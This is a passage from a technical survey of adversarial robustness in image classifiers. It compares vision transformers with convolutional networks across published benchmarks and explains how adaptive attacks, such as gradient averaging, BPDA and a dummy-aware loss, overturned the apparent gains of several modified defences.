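A robust accuracy of 70% could mean that a network is equally robust on every class, or that it correctly classifies nearly all trucks under attack but very few cats. Croce and colleagues broke down the CIFAR-10 results by class and found that robust accuracy varied widely within the same network. It was especially low for deer under l-infinity attacks, but not under l2 attacks.

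Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, looked for the same kind of disparity without running any attacks. For each image, they subtracted the network's highest confidence in any wrong class from its confidence in the correct class, set negative results to zero and multiplied by √(π/2) (about 1.25). They then averaged these scores within each class. Among 17 networks trained for l2 robustness on CIFAR-10, "cat" had the lowest score in 13 and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" had the highest in ten. Because the networks were trained by very different methods, Shah and colleagues attributed the pattern to the images, since cats and dogs look alike and vehicles are distinctive.

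They also concluded that more robust networks treat classes less equally, but that depends on how one measures inequality. In the network with the highest robust accuracy of the 17, the best class, "automobile", scores 0.616 and the worst, "cat", scores 0.283, a gap of 0.333. In a much less robust network from 2019, the best class scores 0.258 and the worst 0.024, a smaller gap of 0.234. But the best class scores more than ten times as high as the worst in the weaker network, and only about twice as high in the stronger one. Every class also scores higher in the stronger network. The paper's own version of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of relative inequality, falls from 0.327 in the weaker network to 0.135 in the stronger one. Croce and colleagues had already found, using real attacks, that the spread between classes shrank relative to the average as average robust accuracy rose.

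Shah and colleagues describe their scores as certified lower bounds on the l2 change needed to alter a prediction, but the raw confidence margin cannot by itself prove robustness. The scores depend on the scale of the logits, which also made cross-entropy attacks unreliable. With softmax confidences, multiplying an ordinary network's logits by a large constant would push the margin on almost every correctly classified image towards 1, and its score towards 1.25, yet that network's robust accuracy is 0% at an l2 bound of 0.5. The margin may still rank classes usefully within one network. After Shah and colleagues tuned the scale to match the ranking by clean accuracy, their ordering of the 17 networks agreed fairly well with RobustBench's (rank correlation 0.871).

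## Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

A convolutional network leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, while a transformer leads its ImageNet table. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better because of their design or their training.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, and a learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token. An image 224 pixels wide and high gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with 768 colour values. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention. Each layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens from their contents, then updates each token with a weighted average of information from all of them. One corner of the image can therefore affect the opposite corner in the first layer. A convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so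 information takes many layers to travel that far. A name such as ViT-B/16 gives the network's size (S, B or L for small, base or large) and the patch width in pixels. Transformers have usable gradients throughout, so AutoAttack runs on them unchanged.

### Early results at very small bounds

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on publicly available ImageNet networks that had no adversarial training. At an l-infinity bound of 0.001, the vision transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 still classified 48.1% and 39.8% of images correctly. The figure was 13.2% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, and 21.6% for the best convolutional network in the comparison.

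That bound is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file, so rounding the attacked image to whole numbers would erase the attack. At 0.01, or about two and a half steps, every network scored 0.1% or less. The early evidence therefore showed that transformers withstand slightly larger changes than convolutional networks do, but both fail well below the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255.

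Shao and colleagues attributed the difference to fine detail. They split PGD attacks into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies), then added only one part back to the image. With the fine part of an attack at 0.01, accuracy was 3.3% for ResNet-50 and 33.4% for ViT-B/16. With the coarse part, it was 59.0% and 55.8%. Putting convolutional layers from a ResNet in front of ViT-B/16 raised its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0%, but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001 from 39.8% to 27.7%. These results fit the idea that convolutional networks rely more on edges and fine textures, which small changes easily disturb. They don't show how a transformer would perform against an attack designed to use only fine patterns, because the researchers filtered the attacks after generating them.

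Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, looked instead at how convolution reuses each filter across the whole image. They trained small networks to distinguish two images, one with a vertical stripe in the middle and the other with a horizontal stripe. Fooling the convolutional network took an l2 change of 12.55, compared with 25.06 for a fully connected network and 27.82 for a transformer. The attack on the convolutional network drew stripes all over the image, each adding to the evidence for the wrong class. The attack on the fully connected network drew mainly one stripe in the centre, the only place where that network had learned to detect one. Benz and colleagues called the link to real vulnerability vague, and a task with two training images is weak evidence for it.

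Shao and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer and provides a guarantee that holds with high probability. At an l2 radius of 0.5, they certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S (a modern convolutional network) and 26.8% for a ResNet-50. Much of the gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet-50 comes from accuracy on noisy images in general. With noise added and a denoising network in front, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of images correctly and the ResNet-50 classified 47.8% correctly.

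### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the early comparisons were unfair. Some compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters (learned weights) to a ViT-B with about 86 million. The networks also differed in their training data, number of epochs (passes through the training set) and augmentation (random alterations to the training images).

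Bai and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a 22-million-parameter ViT with a training recipe that needs no data beyond ImageNet. They trained both for 100 epochs and got nearly identical clean accuracy. Under attack with a perturbation size of 0.001, DeiT-S was ahead, but by much less than in the earlier work. At 4/255, both networks had zero accuracy. They then trained both adversarially at 4/255, using a one-step attack.

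| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.9% | 17.8% | 0% |
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 76.8% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | adversarial | 66.77% | not reported | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | adversarial | 67.38% | not reported | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | adversarial | 66.50% | not reported | 35.50% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU in the usual ResNet-50 eliminated the nine-point gap between it and DeiT-S. Both are activation functions, which a network applies to each internal value between layers. ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. GELU follows a similar curve but is smooth. Convolutional networks traditionally use ReLU and transformers use GELU, and a smooth function appears to make adversarial training work better.

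Bai and colleagues describe changing the activation function as giving the convolutional network part of the transformer's training recipe, though an activation function could equally be called part of the architecture. Either way, the result shows that attention was not needed to close the robustness gap.

The transformer and the ResNet were not trained with identical recipes, and could not have been. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S adversarially with its usual heavy augmentation from the first epoch, it reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack, because the training images had become too hard. Strengthening the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised that to about 44%. With the ResNet's recipe instead, DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under a 100-step attack. AdamW, the transformer's optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), made the ResNet's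 adversarial training collapse.

They found a similar pattern with attacks that paste textured patches over up to 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the ResNet-50 to 49.1%, so the transformer's apparent advantage had come from training on pasted images.

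The transformer still did better, though, on unfamiliar images with no attacker. DeiT-S scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult real photographs, and the ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to ordinary photographs, DeiT-S had an error score of 48.0 and the ResNet-50 had 57.9. Bai and colleagues tried several optimizers, schedules and augmentations on the ResNet, but the best combination only raised its ImageNet-A score to 6.3% and lowered its ImageNet-C error to 52.3. Training the ResNet to copy DeiT-S's outputs didn't transfer the advantage either.

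The ImageNet-A comparison is biased against convolutional networks because the dataset's creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, as Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *EasyRobust*. ImageNet-C's images were not chosen this way, so it is better evidence that the transformer design itself helps with unfamiliar images.

### Why RobustART ranked them differently

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) also tried to align training in *Robust ART*, but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their benchmark, RobustART, which covers 49 published architectures on ImageNet, transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to attacks but less robust to natural corruptions.

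The two studies hardly conflict on attacks. RobustART's ranking covers networks with ordinary training, and the transformers' lead appears at the smallest attack strength, which is 0.5/255 for l-infinity. Against a combination of attacks, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3 at the smallest strength, 0.06 at the middle strength and zero at the largest. Bai and colleagues also found a small transformer lead among networks with ordinary training at a tiny bound. They found parity among adversarially trained networks at 4/255, which RobustART's architecture ranking doesn't cover.

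Even among ordinary networks, whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust depends on the test. Under PGD, Tang and colleagues found DeiT more robust than ResNeXt, a convolutional family, at a perturbation size of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under the one-step FGSM attack.

Results on natural corruptions do conflict, and much of the conflict comes from what counts as "aligned" training. Tang and colleagues gave every network the same light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). That suits a ResNet, but a transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images and overfits without stronger augmentation. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% clean accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, where higher scores are better, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0 and the ResNet-50 scored 41.4.

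When Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with the full transformer recipe, its ImageNet-C score rose to 41.5, level with the ResNet-50. This removed the ResNet-50's lead but didn't reproduce the ten-point transformer lead that Bai and colleagues found with DeiT-S. ViT-B/16 is larger than DeiT-S and may need still more data or regularisation. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times the size of the standard ImageNet training set, raised ViT-B/16's score to 50.2 but raised the ResNet-50's by only 1.3 points.

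Tang and colleagues report RobustART's attack scores as one minus the attack's success rate, not as robust accuracy. One of their networks scores 75.8 under attack with a clean accuracy of 74.7%, which would be impossible if the score were the share of all test images classified correctly. A network with low clean accuracy can therefore look better on this scale than on RobustBench's.

### MLP-Mixers: patches without attention

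The MLP-Mixer helps separate the effect of patches from that of attention. It splits the image into patches as a ViT does, but combines them through ordinary fully connected layers, whose weights are the same for every image.

When Shao and colleagues tested attacks of size 0.001, Mixer-B/16, which has no attention, kept 34.5% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for ViT-B/16 and 13.2% for the ResNet-50. Swin-S, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, kept only 7.9%. Attention was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting these small attacks. RobustART likewise found that Swin transformers behaved more like convolutional networks than like ViTs, perhaps because their windows also make them work locally.

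Benz and colleagues found much the same with PGD at 0.3/255, which left Mixer-B/16 wrong on 63.4% of images, ViT-B/16 on 63.6% and a ResNet-50 on 86.3%. At 0.1/255, the attack raised the error rate of the larger Mixer-L/16 by about 21 points, from 20.0% to 41.1%, and that of the ResNet-50 by about 29 points, from 7.0% to 35.8%. The Mixer's error rate under attack was higher only because it made more errors before the attack.

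Mixers were particularly vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to many different images. They also gained less than ViTs from adversarial training when Tang and colleagues trained both on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. At the smallest attack strength, ViT-B/16's score rose from 22.3 to 51.7 and Mixer-B/16's from 19.9 to 32.4. Clean accuracy also rose, by 3.3 points for the ViT and 5.7 for the Mixer. This is unusual for adversarial training and probably happened because both networks had badly overfitted under light augmentation.

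### ConvNeXt, and convolutions at the front of a transformer

By 2023, ConvNeXt was available as a stronger convolutional network than the ResNet-50 to compare with transformers. It has features taken from transformers, including GELU and a first stage that cuts the image into patches. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained small ConvNeXt and ViT networks adversarially at 4/255 and improved the training one step at a time. They also replaced each network's first stage, called a patch stem, with a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image gradually through a few small overlapping convolutions. The robust accuracies (in percent) are as follows.

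| Training, each row adding to the last | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Start from an ordinary trained network | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Training matters more than architecture here. Each network gains between 11 and 14 points from the first row to the last, while the best final ConvNeXt and the best final ViT differ by only 1.4 points. The ranking also depends on which row is compared. With convolutional stems, ViT-S leads ConvNeXt by 2.1 points in the second row and trails it by 3.5 in the third. ViT-S needed the longer training schedule before heavy augmentation helped.

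The new stem added 4.1 points to the final ViT and 0.9 to the final ConvNeXt. Shao and colleagues, however, had found that convolutional layers at the front of a transformer made it easier to attack. Their network had ordinary training, which encourages the use of any fine detail that helps on clean images. Adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile detail, so the same kind of layer may learn more useful features. Their front end was also much larger, a whole ResNet feature extractor, while the new stem had only four layers.

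A third network in the study, isotropic ConvNeXt, keeps the layout of a ViT but replaces attention with convolution and changes little else. With patch stems, about 22 million parameters each and the same 300-epoch training, it scored 44.2% and ViT-S scored 44.0%. With convolutional stems, it scored 45.9% and ViT-S scored 48.1%. Attention may work better than convolution after a convolutional stem, but one pair of networks is weak evidence for that.

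At a larger size, after 250 epochs of training with a two-step attack, ConvNeXt-B with the new stem reached 56.1% robust accuracy and ViT-B reached 54.7%. Singh and colleagues concluded that neither architecture was clearly better, because ConvNeXt was more robust to the attack used in training and ViT was more robust to attacks bounded by other norms.

### A transformer overtakes the WideResNets on CIFAR-10

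Transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10, where 50,000 small training images are too few for them. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViTs with two-by-two-pixel patches on the same 50 million synthetic images used to train the best WideResNet-70-16 of 2023.

ViT-B/2 relied heavily on the synthetic images. In a shorter trial, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on CIFAR-10 images. With nine synthetic images for every real one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. The main results, under AutoAttack at 8/255, are listed below with those of the two strongest plain WideResNets.

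| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 50 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
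| WideResNet-94-16 | more than 302 million | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The paper reports 74.94% for the longest run in its results table and 74.97% in its text. Both figures are higher than the score of RobustBench's leader, WideResNet-94-16.

With the same amount of training data and number of epochs, ViT-B/2 leads WideResNet-70-16 by just 0.62 points, or 62 images out of 10,000. Part of this lead comes from tuning. Both networks were trained with the TRADES loss, whose setting β controls how much weight robustness gets relative to clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues used a β of 3 for the transformer. At 5, the value that earlier work had found best for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 scored 70.98% and its lead fell to 0.29 points. They also compared these settings on the test images, which slightly favours the setting that scores best. On CIFAR-100, the two networks were 0.07 points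 apart after the same number of epochs.

The tie is still a good result for the transformer, because ViT-B/2 has less than a third of the WideResNet's parameters, needs 21.9 billion arithmetic operations per image rather than 38.8 billion, and has higher clean accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also changed the optimizer from plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to Lion, so they tested whether Lion explained the gain. Lion improved the result for a smaller WideResNet-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so SGD was probably not holding WideResNets back. ViT-B/2 depended heavily on Lion and reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD. However, the SGD run used a learning rate taken from the WideResNet work, so SGD may still work for ViTs with a different rate.

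Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 beat the previous record, 71.07% by a modified WideResNet-70-16, by 3.9 points, but it trained for 10,000 epochs and the WideResNet for 2,000. With 2,000 epochs of training, ViT-L/2 was 1.1 points ahead, so about 2.8 points of that gain came from training five times as long. Wu and colleagues did not give a WideResNet the same extra training. From their reported speeds, the long ViT-L/2 run took about 16 times as much computing time as the 2,000-epoch ViT-B/2 run. If computing time is proportional to the number of arithmetic operations, the long run used roughly nine times as much computation as the 2023 WideResNet-70-16.

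The WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues is a fairer comparison in training length, since Wu and colleagues report that it also trained for 10,000 epochs. But it learned from six times as many synthetic images, from a better generator. The transformer still won by 1.26 points, which is evidence in its favour. Wu and colleagues could not test both designs on the other team's images because they lacked access to them. The two networks' common baseline consists only of the test set, the bound and the attack. The results show that a transformer can match or beat WideResNets on CIFAR-10 given enough synthetic data, but it remains unknown how much of the final margin is due to the architecture.

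### ImageNet standings and the effect of scale

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a study of human judgments, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong ImageNet networks under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 randomly sampled images.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
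| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Only ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are close in size, and their 300-epoch training was also similar. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 images. Wang lists what appear to be the same two networks at 58.5% and 59.6% on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, a gap half as large. The ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with a different optimizer, so its low score is weak evidence about convolution.

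Published scores for the same architecture can differ by more than the gaps found in most comparisons between architectures. At 4/255, Mao and colleagues report 43.0% for ViT-B/16, while Singh and colleagues report 50.0% after only 50 epochs from a pre-trained start and list another group's ViT-B/16 at 53.5%. Swin-B ranges from 47.4% in EasyRobust to 56.2% in the list of Singh and colleagues. Depending on which published networks are compared, either vision transformers or convolutional networks can appear several points better.

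Larger models, more data and more computation have produced far higher scores. Wang's largest network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its training drew on a collection of more than a billion captioned web images and used about 12 times the computation of the Swin-L above. To reduce computation, Wang's team trained first on images shrunk to 84 pixels with a two-step attack, then much more briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. Because web images have no class labels, a frozen text model turned the captions into training targets.

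The same work includes a small test of architectures trained with a shared recipe. Trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2% under 20-step PGD and ViT-B/16 scored 52.5%. With 400 million web images added, ViT-L/16 scored 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where transformers caught up once they had enough images. However, the networks trained on more data were also larger, and Wang's team had chosen the recipe's settings in trials on ViT-B/16. The team left out Swin because its attention windows did not fit the shrunken images.

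### A checklist for a matched comparison

Researchers disagree about how to match training when comparing vision transformers with convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues made the training as similar as they could. Shao and colleagues used networks that their developers had tuned separately, because a shared setting can favour one design. RobustART's ViT-B/16, which was trained on too little data, supports that concern, but the wide range of published ViT-B/16 scores shows the risk of relying on separate tuning. A reasonable compromise is to give each design the same resources and the same number of tuning trials.

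1. Parameters. Networks should be close in size, ideally at two or more sizes, since a lead at one size may not hold at another.
2. Compute. Epochs alone are not enough, because attack steps and the cost per image also count. Singh and colleagues treat 50 epochs with a two-step attack as equal to 75 with one step or 37.5 with three.
3. Data. This includes synthetic images, the quality of their generator, and any pre-training. Even pre-training on the same ImageNet images added between 4 and 10 points in the table of Singh and colleagues.
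4. Augmentation. Each design needs its own tuning, including when the heavy augmentation begins. ConvNeXt training failed outright when Singh and colleagues combined heavy augmentation with a random start.
5. Optimizer. Each design should get one that suits it, with its own learning rate, and a cross-check like the one Wu and colleagues ran with Lion. The activation function belongs in the same check.
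6. Epsilon. Scores at several bounds guard against a ranking that holds only at 0.001, and ordinary and adversarially trained networks need separate rankings.
7. Attack. Every network should face the same full attack on the same images, and enough of them. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained pair differed by 0.01 points on 50,000 images. On RobustBench's 5,000, Singh and colleagues list the same pair at 35.5% and 36.6%, with the transformer ahead.

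## Modified networks whose scores fell under tailored attacks

AutoAttack works well on transformers and ordinary convolutional networks because their gradients are usable and because an attacker can fool them by raising a wrong class's score above the right one's. Some researchers have added components that break one of these two conditions. The five designs below all looked more robust than they were until someone tailored an attack to the added component.

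Florian Tramèr and three colleagues had found the same problem on a larger scale in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences they tested, which came from leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The share of defence papers with such a test had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by choosing better among existing techniques.

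### k-Winners-Take-All: a network that jumps

A ReLU treats each internal value separately. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed an activation function that compares all the values in a layer, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

The number k is set to a fixed share of the layer's values, 10% or 20% in the main experiments. Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k is 2. It passes on the two largest values, 3.00 and 2.01. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.02, the layer passes on the third value instead of the second. The next layer applies entirely different weights to the third value, so the output can jump. In a wide network, these jumps are so closely spaced that almost any small change to the image causes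 one.

Xiao and colleagues wanted a network whose adversarial examples were "evasive rather than eliminated". They expected BPDA, which replaces a hard-to-differentiate step with a smooth approximation, to fail because its errors would build up from layer to layer. With adversarial training, their ResNet-18 classified 50.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest of their attacks, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU.

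They also checked for gradient masking by attacking the network with examples computed on other networks. These transfer attacks did less damage than the direct ones, which seemed to be evidence against masking. But Tramèr and colleagues argue that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because separately trained networks can represent images very differently. Such an attack can hardly disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the original transfer test weak, and notes that it left out attackers who have the training data and can query the network.

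Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD and raised the number of steps from 40 to 400. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss close to a clean image, they saw plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even though they changed the input by no more than 0.1%. The gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next.

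They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood. At each of 100 steps, the attack sampled 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, or two million samples per image in total. Accuracy fell to 0% for a network with ordinary training and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training gave almost no protection with the new activation, probably because the attack used to generate training examples could not find the ones that would fool the network.

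The k-Winners-Take-All entry on RobustBench is a DenseNet-121, not the ResNet-18 that scored 0.16% under the averaging attack. The DenseNet's robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, and one run of APGD with cross-entropy and 30 restarts of Square Attack then lowered it to 7.40%. The averaging attack might well lower it further.

### A stable neural ODE block: disturbances that fade

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to make the effect of an attack die away inside the network. An ordinary network first turns the image into a list of features, z(0). A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) then moves the features through a notional time, from 0 to T, following a learned rule:

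dz/dt = f(z)

A final linear layer classifies the result, z(T). An equilibrium is a point z* where f(z*) = 0, so features that start there stay there. It is stable, in the sense used here, if features that start nearby drift back towards it. The simplest case is f(z) = −(z − z*), for which

z(T) − z* = e^(−T) · (z(0) − z*)

With T = 5, which most of the experiments used, a disturbance shrinks to 0.7% of its original size. Kang and colleagues trained f with penalties that encourage this behaviour around the features of the training images. They also fixed the final layer's weights to keep the classes as far apart as possible.

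This kind of stability protects only against small changes to the features, while the norm bound limits changes to the image. The base network can turn an imperceptible change to the image into a large change in the features. If that change moves the features close enough to another class's equilibrium, the ODE will carry them there just as reliably as to the correct one. Kang and colleagues also proved that, when features vary continuously, no continuous f can make almost all of them stable equilibria.

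The contraction that weakens a disturbance also weakens the gradient that an attacker needs, and in the simple example both shrink by the same factor. Kang and colleagues' own results suggest that the weaker gradient mattered for an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity bound of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy without the block | Accuracy with the block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
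| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| Targeted FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the four attacks on the base network but the strongest on the modified one. The block raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points against the gradient attacks and by only 3 against Square Attack. On the base network, all four attacks together lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points more than the best single attack. The difference was 4.45 points on the modified network, because each attack missed many adversarial examples that another could find.

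In another experiment, Kang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 network under AutoAttack at an l2 bound of 0.5. Its accuracy was 4.33% with T = 6, 30.66% with T = 7 and 78.80% with T = 8, while clean accuracy stayed at about 88%. The training objective contained no attacked images. The best l2 score on RobustBench at that bound is 84.97%, which an adversarially trained network achieved on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. Kang and colleagues attributed the improvement to features settling closer to their equilibria, but a gradient too weak to guide the attack would produce the same jump.

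On CIFAR-10, a modified network had 55.59% accuracy under a direct PGD attack but 34% on PGD examples computed on a ResNet-18 without an ODE. The researchers themselves suggested gradient masking as a possible reason for the difference.

RobustBench's version adds the block to a WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 and first scored 71.28%, 4.7 points above the base network's 66.56%. The maintainers then computed APGD examples on the base network and tried them on the modified one. Together with AutoAttack, these lowered the modified network's score to 64.20%, 2.4 points below the base network's. Both networks' scores are upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that the block does harm, but there is no longer evidence that it improves robustness. Clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher with the block.

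The numerical solver in a neural ODE can also hide adversarial examples from an attack. It solves the network's differential equation in small steps, and adaptive solvers choose the step sizes separately for each input. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) tested a different stabilised design and a plain neural ODE. Under PGD, the plain one had some robust accuracy with an adaptive solver but 0% with two fixed-step solvers. The paper attributes the apparent robustness of both designs to gradient masking by the adaptive solvers.

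### MeanSparse: flattening small variations

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified networks that had already finished adversarial training. Their operator sits in front of every activation function. For each channel (the output of one filter), it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values over the training set. It replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself:

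output = μ if |input − μ| ≤ ασ, and output = input otherwise

If a channel has a mean of 1.0 and ασ is 0.1, inputs of 0.93 and 1.08 both become 1.0, while 1.12 passes through unchanged. Amini and colleagues reasoned that values near the mean are common and so carry little information, which means a network can discard these small variations and prevent an attacker from exploiting them.

Inside the band the output is constant, so the gradient through it is zero. Amini and colleagues added the operator after training partly because they recognised that a zero gradient would interfere with training. It interferes with gradient attacks in the same way. An attacker might succeed by pushing several values just past the edges of their bands, but the gradient inside the bands can't be used to find those edges.

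How they chose the band's width may have made the problem worse. They tried several values of α and kept the one that gave the highest robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. If the attack used to measure robustness stalls on flat bands, this procedure favours the width that stalls it most.

RobustBench's maintainers reran both versions of APGD with BPDA, which computes the gradient using a substitute for the flat operator. The scores below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

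| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Both apparent gains disappeared. The larger network's 0.6-point deficit is small enough that the additional attacks on the MeanSparse version might explain it, but the smaller network's 2.1-point deficit is harder to explain that way.

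Amini and colleagues also reported records under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 (44.78%), ImageNet (62.12%) and CIFAR-10 with l2 attacks (87.28%). The ImageNet figure matches the highest AutoAttack score that VanillaBench found on that leaderboard. Because their other CIFAR-10 gains did not hold up under BPDA, these records need the same test before anyone treats them as improvements.

### Dummy classes: the attack aims at the wrong target

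The first three designs hinder the attack's search for adversarial examples. A dummy-class defence can leave the gradients intact and still defeat AutoAttack, because AutoAttack optimises the wrong objective. Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed one such defence, DUCAT, in 2024.

One defense adds a dummy class for each real class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has 20 logits instead of 10. It trains the network to label a clean image of a cat "cat" and an attacked one "dummy cat", then converts "dummy cat" back to "cat" at test time. The aim was to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that comes from forcing clean and attacked images into the same class.

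For an ordinary classifier, an attack on an image of class y succeeds when

z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i < 0

For a dummy-class defence, the attacker must beat both the real class y and its dummy, which has index y + K:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max_{i∉{y, y+K}} z_i < 0

Suppose an attacked image of a cat has logits of 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog", with everything else lower. The first expression is 2 − 5 = −3, which would count as a success against an ordinary classifier. The second is 5 − 4 = +1, so the system still answers "cat". Any image that makes the second expression negative also makes the first negative, but many images make only the first negative. An attack that only lowers the "cat" logit will often push the image into "dummy cat", where the network was trained to put such images.

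Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, changed the attack's loss to match the second condition. Their attack raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the real class and one for its dummy:

α · CE(z, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z, y + K), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_{y+K})))

The weight α focuses the attack on lowering whichever of the two logits is higher. With c at about 2, which worked best in one test, α is 0.002 for the attacked cat above, so the attack focuses almost entirely on lowering "dummy cat". If that logit falls from 5 to 3, α rises to 0.12 and the attack starts to lower "cat" as well. A hard switch between the two was less effective. The attack also divides the logits by the gap between the top two, which guards against vanishing gradients.

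The results for three CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 show how much the choice of goal matters. Each network combines DUCAT with a different adversarial training method.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

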